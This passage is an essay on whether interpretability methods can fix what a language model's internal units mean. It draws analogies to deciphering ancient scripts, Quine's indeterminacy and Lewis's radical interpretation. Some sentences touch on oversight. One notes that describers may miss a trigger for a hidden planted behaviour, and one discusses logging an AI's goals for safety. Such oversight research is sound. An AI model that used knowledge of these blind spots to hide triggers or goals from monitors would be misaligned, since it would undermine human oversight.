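A describer uses English much as Snyder and colleagues' program used Hebrew to read Ugaritic. The comparison fits best when researchers train a describer on one network and use it on a close relative. According to *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), describers and reconstructors trained for one model lose little FVE on lightly fine-tuned versions of it. Karvonen and colleagues also relied on the similarity between related models when their oracle, trained only on the original Gemma, read the versions with secret words.

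The relationship between a network's activations and English is harder to establish than the one between Ugaritic and Hebrew. Linguists can reject a match between Hebrew and Ugaritic words if it breaks the usual patterns of sound change. A language model's activations resemble English because the network learned from English text, but nobody has comparable rules for how a concept in the activations should appear in words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a describer may be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a network.

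A scholar can leave a Ugaritic word untranslated if it has no Hebrew cognate. A describer is not trained to leave such gaps, so it writes several fluent passages about every activation, even those that English may have no good words for.

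## Do experiments on a network settle what its units mean?

Researchers can change one part of a network and see how its output changes, whereas a scholar can't change one sign on a tablet from Knossos and see whether the storeroom then sends out wool instead of sheep. Researchers can also run the network on as much text as they like and see every input and output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, add that researchers can measure activations exactly, repeat an experiment perfectly and intervene at any point. They can alter one copy of a network and keep an identical copy for comparison. They can also build a network that follows a procedure of their choice and test their methods against that known answer.

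Experiments on a network can reveal a lot about what a unit does, but how far they settle what it means depends on which other meanings it might have had.

### Removing, adding and swapping

A probe can detect information that a network never uses. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Someone with the right apparatus might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't represent it. By their standard, an activation represents something only if it carries information about it, affects the network's behaviour in a relevant way, and can misrepresent it.

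The simplest way to test for an effect is ablation, which means switching a unit off and measuring what the network can no longer do. This can understate the unit's importance if other parts of the network take over its role, as happened in studies cited by *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026). It can also overstate the unit's importance if the unit serves several purposes at once or if the rest of the network never normally receives a zero from it.

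Steering adds a feature instead of removing one. If h is the activation and d the feature's direction, the researcher replaces h with h + αd, where α sets the strength. In the best-known example, from 2024, Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for photographs of it. When researchers held the feature at ten times its highest normal value, the model described itself as the bridge. This links the feature to the bridge in both the model's input and its output. But the model's behaviour at a value that never occurs in ordinary use is weak evidence of what the feature does at ordinary values.

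Steering can also have an effect that does not depend on the feature's meaning. In 2025, Lindsey added concepts to a Claude model's activations and tested whether the model could report them. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports that Lederman and Mahowald later showed that the results establish only that the model can notice some interference, not that it has direct access to which concept was added.

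Activation patching keeps the values realistic by taking them from another run. Millière and Buckner give this example:

1. Run the network on "The capital of France is" and store its activations. It answers "Paris".
2. Run it on "The capital of Germany is". It answers "Berlin".
3. Run the German prompt again, but replace one component's activation with the stored one from the French prompt. Measure how much more probable "Paris" becomes.

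A large increase means that the component carries something that differs between the prompts and affects the answer. This might be the country or the answer "Paris". A researcher could test this by inserting the same stored activation into a run on "The main language of Germany is". The answer should change to "French" if the component carries the country, but probably not if it carries only "Paris". Experiments are good at settling questions where each proposed meaning predicts a different result.

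The evidence is stronger when researchers know the right answer in advance. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to follow two rules. After one cue, the network had to find where a token had appeared earlier in the prompt and copy the token that followed it. After another, it had to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. In six of the networks, ablation confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components.

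### One network, two explanations

Experiments cannot distinguish between explanations that always predict the same results. The blog post *Paper Spotlight* (2025) illustrates this with a small network that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Of the network's three hidden neurons, h₁ copies the first input, h₂ copies the second, and h₃ is 1 only if both inputs are 1. The output is 1 if h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃ is greater than 0.5.

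| Inputs | h₁, h₂, h₃ | h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |

Ablating h₃ changes only the last row, where the sum becomes 2 and the output becomes 1. That is good evidence that h₃ detects when both inputs are 1. It doesn't tell us how the network as a whole computes XOR, and the post gives two explanations:

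- **OR explanation.** The network computes "the first input but not the second" (h₁ − h₃) and "the second but not the first" (h₂ − h₃). The output is 1 if either is true.
- **AND explanation.** The network computes "not both" (1 − h₃) and "at least one" (h₁ + h₂ − h₃). The output is 1 if both are true.

Both explanations are correct for all four inputs. Interventions on the neurons can't distinguish them either, because each explanation only regroups the terms of the same sum. Forcing the neurons into combinations that never occur naturally doesn't help. If h₃ is set to 1 when only the second input is 1, a signal in the OR explanation becomes −1. If h₃ is set to 0 when both inputs are 1, a signal in the AND explanation becomes 2. Neither value means true or false, so each explanation fails for at least one forced combination.

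The post discusses a larger study by Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained networks on Boolean functions such as XOR and kept the networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. They searched for explanations in two ways that are common in interpretability research.

One way to interpret a network is to find a circuit, a subset of the neurons and connections that gives the right outputs on its own, and then interpret its parts as logical operations. In one XOR network, Méloux and colleagues found 85 such circuits, with 45,543 valid interpretations in total, or about 536 per circuit. Another way is to start with an algorithm and look for parts of the network that correspond to its variables, using swaps like the one with Paris and Berlin as a causal test. This gave 159 successful matches. These counts exclude explanations that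 differed only by relabelling.

Larger networks leave even more room for this. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour almost equally well. This happens because very different sets of numbers can have nearly the same sum, and with thousands of connections such coincidences are unavoidable. Suppose four connections contribute 1, 2, 3 and 4 to a total, and the network outputs "yes" whenever the total is above 4.5. The connections worth 1 and 4 are enough to produce a "yes", and so are the connections worth 2 and 3.

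### Do the explanations really disagree?

One reply is that many of these explanations differ only in wording, which is fair for the XOR network above. The OR and AND explanations predict the same output whatever anyone does to the three neurons, so someone who knows one can't predict anything new by learning the other.

Bayat Makou and colleagues found evidence that differences between circuits in language models can be superficial too. They used a copying task, in which a network reads a sequence such as A B C D and later has to produce D after seeing A B C again. They varied how common the tokens were and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, but connections found with only one group of tokens also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most groups achieved at least 99% of the circuits'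 performance. The search algorithm had apparently selected different connections from among interchangeable ones.

Their experiment with two known rules showed that the same tests can detect a real difference. The tests could still have missed very small effects, and they didn't examine individual features inside a component. The researchers also found that a common, more lenient circuit test, which keeps extra connections, can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Some published circuits may therefore pass only because the test was lenient.

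Some disagreements are substantive. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven reasonable choices of method and found differing circuits that were not interchangeable. An online replication of Méloux and colleagues' work, *How far can observation take us*, compared circuits that were all correct on the four XOR inputs. After training without noise, one circuit performed better under small disturbances, while another did better on inputs far outside the normal range. These circuits make different predictions, so they can't be rewordings of each other. Neither was clearly closer to the full network, but the comparison used only inputs and outputs, and interventions inside the circuits might distinguish them.

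Méloux and colleagues accept that we may not need a unique explanation. Any explanation that reliably predicts or controls a network is enough for someone who wants only to do that, but finding out how the network really works requires stricter tests. A false explanation may also fit because the method had so many to choose from, as with the Sanskrit key for SIGIL. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes this problem, and its title alludes to a brain-scanning study that found apparent activity in a dead fish.

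### Comparing explanations without stating them

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes defining two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

By this definition, the OR and AND explanations describe different algorithms, even though both fit the three-neuron network. Someone could build an XOR network with two hidden neurons, one for "the first input but not the second" and one for "the second but not the first". The OR explanation fits this network, but the AND explanation doesn't, because both neurons are 0 when the inputs are 0, 0 and also when they are 1, 1, so nothing in the hidden layer can represent "not both" or "at least one".

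Nobody can list every network that implements an explanation, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence from samples. To compare two networks, they proceed as follows:

1. Make a variant of each network by changing components that play no part in the task. The variant should still follow the same algorithm.
2. Check whether each network's activations are at least as similar to its own variant's as to the other network's. Similarity here means how well a linear transformation turns one set of activations into the other.
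3. Repeat this n times and count the comparisons, s out of 2n, in which the network's own variant was at least as close.

The score is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If two networks follow the same algorithm, their own variants should win about half the time, so the number of wins, s, is about equal to the number of rounds, n, and the score is close to 1. If 100 rounds give 190 wins out of 200, the score is 1 − |1.9 − 1| = 0.1, which suggests different algorithms.

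Sun and Toneva tested this on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it, four based on sorting and two on counting, built them into networks and made 100 variants of each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. The average score was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between the sorting and counting groups, so the score also reflected how closely related the algorithms were.

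They then tested language models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Earlier studies had found one circuit for this task in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, and 0.13 between models from different families. This agrees with the earlier studies, but models in the same family also share their design and training data, which could by themselves make the models' activations similar.

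Researchers need to know which components are irrelevant to the task before they can make the variants, so the method depends on the circuit searches that Méloux and colleagues found to be ambiguous. It also doesn't identify the shared algorithm. It could let researchers study a small network in place of a large one, but they would still have to interpret the small one.

### Rabbits and rabbit parts

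Researchers who agree on a network's algorithm might still disagree about what its variables represent. Williams and colleagues separate a representation's vehicle, such as a direction in activation space, from its content, the thing it represents. Ablation and patching are good ways to find vehicles. To identify their content, a researcher also needs a view about what makes a vehicle represent one thing and not another. Content might depend on what activates the vehicle, what the vehicle causes, what it did during training, or how it relates to other vehicles.

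For example, a unit in an image network might represent cats or cat-shaped things. Suppose a china cat activates it, and the network answers "cat". The unit is wrong if it represents cats, but if it represents cat-shaped things, it is right and the error comes later. Patching can show that the unit caused the answer, but this would be true under either interpretation. A researcher could check the training labels, which might show whether china cats counted as cats. If the data contained no china cats, the question of which one the unit represents may have no answer.

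The philosopher W. V. Quine made a more general argument in *Word and Object* (1960). He imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to translate the word for "same", and an unusual translation of that word could make an unusual translation of "gavagai" fit the speaker's answers.

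Quine's thesis of the indeterminacy of translation holds that incompatible translations could fit everything the speakers would ever say, and that no further fact would make one of them correct. This goes further than relabelling ambiguity, which usually disappears once a decipherer can see what the signs refer to. In Quine's example, a linguist can see the rabbit that prompts a speaker's word and still can't determine which translation of the word is correct.

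Quine's claim also goes further than the underdetermination that *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds throughout interpretability research. Underdetermination means that the evidence fits several incompatible explanations, one of which may still be true. Quine denied that there was any fact about which one is correct.

Experiments on a network can exclude many alternative meanings that a decipherer would struggle to exclude. If a unit might mean "rabbit" or "hare", researchers can show the network hares, and if it might mean "rabbit" or "pet", they can show it wild rabbits and hamsters. They cannot separate "rabbit" from "undetached rabbit parts" in this way, because the two always appear together. For the same reason, an engineer who chooses "rabbit" will predict the network's behaviour just as well.

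The mathematician Max Newman raised another difficulty in 1928. Bertrand Russell had argued that we know the outside world only through its structure, meaning the pattern of relations among things. Newman replied that we would then know almost nothing about it except how many things there are. Suppose we know only that some relation links three things in a chain, as when sharks eat salmon and salmon eat herring. A spoon, a key and a coin fit this description too, because we can define a relation that holds between the spoon and the key and between the key and the coin. To say anything informative, we have to specify the relation, such as eating.

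An explanation of a network is open to this objection if researchers may group its states however they like. With enough states, they could find the structure of almost any algorithm somewhere. Interventions answer part of the objection well, because they require the parts to affect each other as the algorithm specifies, and an arbitrary list of pairs wouldn't do that. But a causal chain inside the network could still stand for either who eats whom or who is heavier than whom. Researchers have to settle which by tracing the chain back to the inputs and forward to the outputs, and even that can fail if the heavier fish always eats the lighter one.

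### Beliefs and goals

Safety researchers often want to know what an AI system believes or is trying to do, and they can't learn this from a list of its active concepts alone. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) points out that the concepts "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether a system represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Researchers also need to know the system's attitude to a proposition, since it may represent an earthquake because it believes one has happened or because it wants to cause one. Chalmers's long-term goal is "thought logging", a record of a system's most relevant beliefs, goals and other attitudes over time. He uses these words broadly enough that even a thermostat can have a goal, so his proposal doesn't require AI systems to have minds.

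Philosophers have studied a similar task in people. In *Radical interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagined that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and have to work out his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words. Donald Davidson had earlier posed a harder version, in which the interpreter knows only Karl's behaviour. Network researchers are close to Lewis's starting point, because they have all the physical facts that matter about the network. They can also rerun it.

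Physical facts don't come labelled as beliefs or desires, so Lewis added constraints on interpretation. The interpreter should assume, for example, that Karl, the person being interpreted, mostly believes what someone with his evidence ought to believe, and that his actions make sense given his beliefs and desires. Lewis thought that if two very different interpretations ever satisfied all the known constraints perfectly, this would show only that we had not found them all.

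*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026), a conference abstract, argues, however, that incompatible sets of beliefs and desires may fit an AI agent equally well, even if we assume it is ideally rational. If so, what a thought log records would depend partly on who wrote it.

For example, suppose an AI agent backs up a disk whenever the backup costs less than 10 units. It may believe that the disk has a 1% chance of failing and regard a failure as a loss of 1,000 units, or believe that the chance is 10% and regard the loss as 100. The expected loss is 10 units either way. To tell these apart, we could offer the agent a bet that pays 100 units if the disk fails, which should be worth 1 unit to it at 1% and 10 units at 10%. But if the agent cares only a tenth as much about everything that happens after a failure, the bet is also worth 1 unit at 10%, and no choice of this kind can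 distinguish the two interpretations.

Access to the agent's activations may help. A unit looks more like part of a belief if changing it alters both the agent's decision and its answers about how reliable disks are, and more like part of a goal if changing it alters the decision but not those answers. However, an agent might represent only the expected loss of 10 units, in which case there would be no separate belief and desire to find. Williams and colleagues cite a proposal by the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Ben Levinstein that suits such cases. It treats representations as more or less like beliefs, depending on how well they meet several requirements.

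Lewis later admitted in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983) that he had stated his problem too individualistically, because facts about others of Karl's kind also matter. It isn't obvious what an AI system's kind would be. It might include only exact copies, or every model trained in a similar way.

### Units with no human word

All these examples assume that we could state the right meaning. A network may also track something people have no word for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish concepts that people lack now but could learn, with effort or a good explanation, from "alien concepts", which no one could effectively translate into human terms. If many of a network's important concepts are alien, interpretability research may be impossible in principle. They call the hope that this isn't so "explanatory optimism", and its weaker form holds that people can understand most of the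 important behaviour of such systems. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument that it is true and call for others to prove or refute it.

Lacking a word for what a unit responds to is not a serious problem in itself. Suppose a unit is active in legal texts, more strongly in old ones, and most strongly just before a change of subject. No single word means this, but that description is enough to predict when the unit will be active. Researchers can also identify an unnamed unit by number, find out what removing it does, and use it to monitor or steer the network.

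An automatic method might still label this unit "legal writing", but harder comparisons can show when a label is too broad. If a unit reappears in many training runs and has consistent effects, but nobody can write a description that predicts its activity, it may represent something people don't have a concept for. It may also be a mixture of several ordinary concepts, or the descriptions may just be bad. Such a unit would be worth investigating further, but it wouldn't prove that the network has a concept people lack.

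People can sometimes learn a concept from examples when nobody can explain it in words. In 2023, Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a chess program far stronger than any person, and selected positions that illustrated them. Four grandmasters studied AlphaZero's moves in some of these positions and then did better on others. Four players are too few to show how widely this works. Chess also makes it easier, because a stronger player can supply the right move. For most units in a language model, a learner could practise only on the network's own behaviour.
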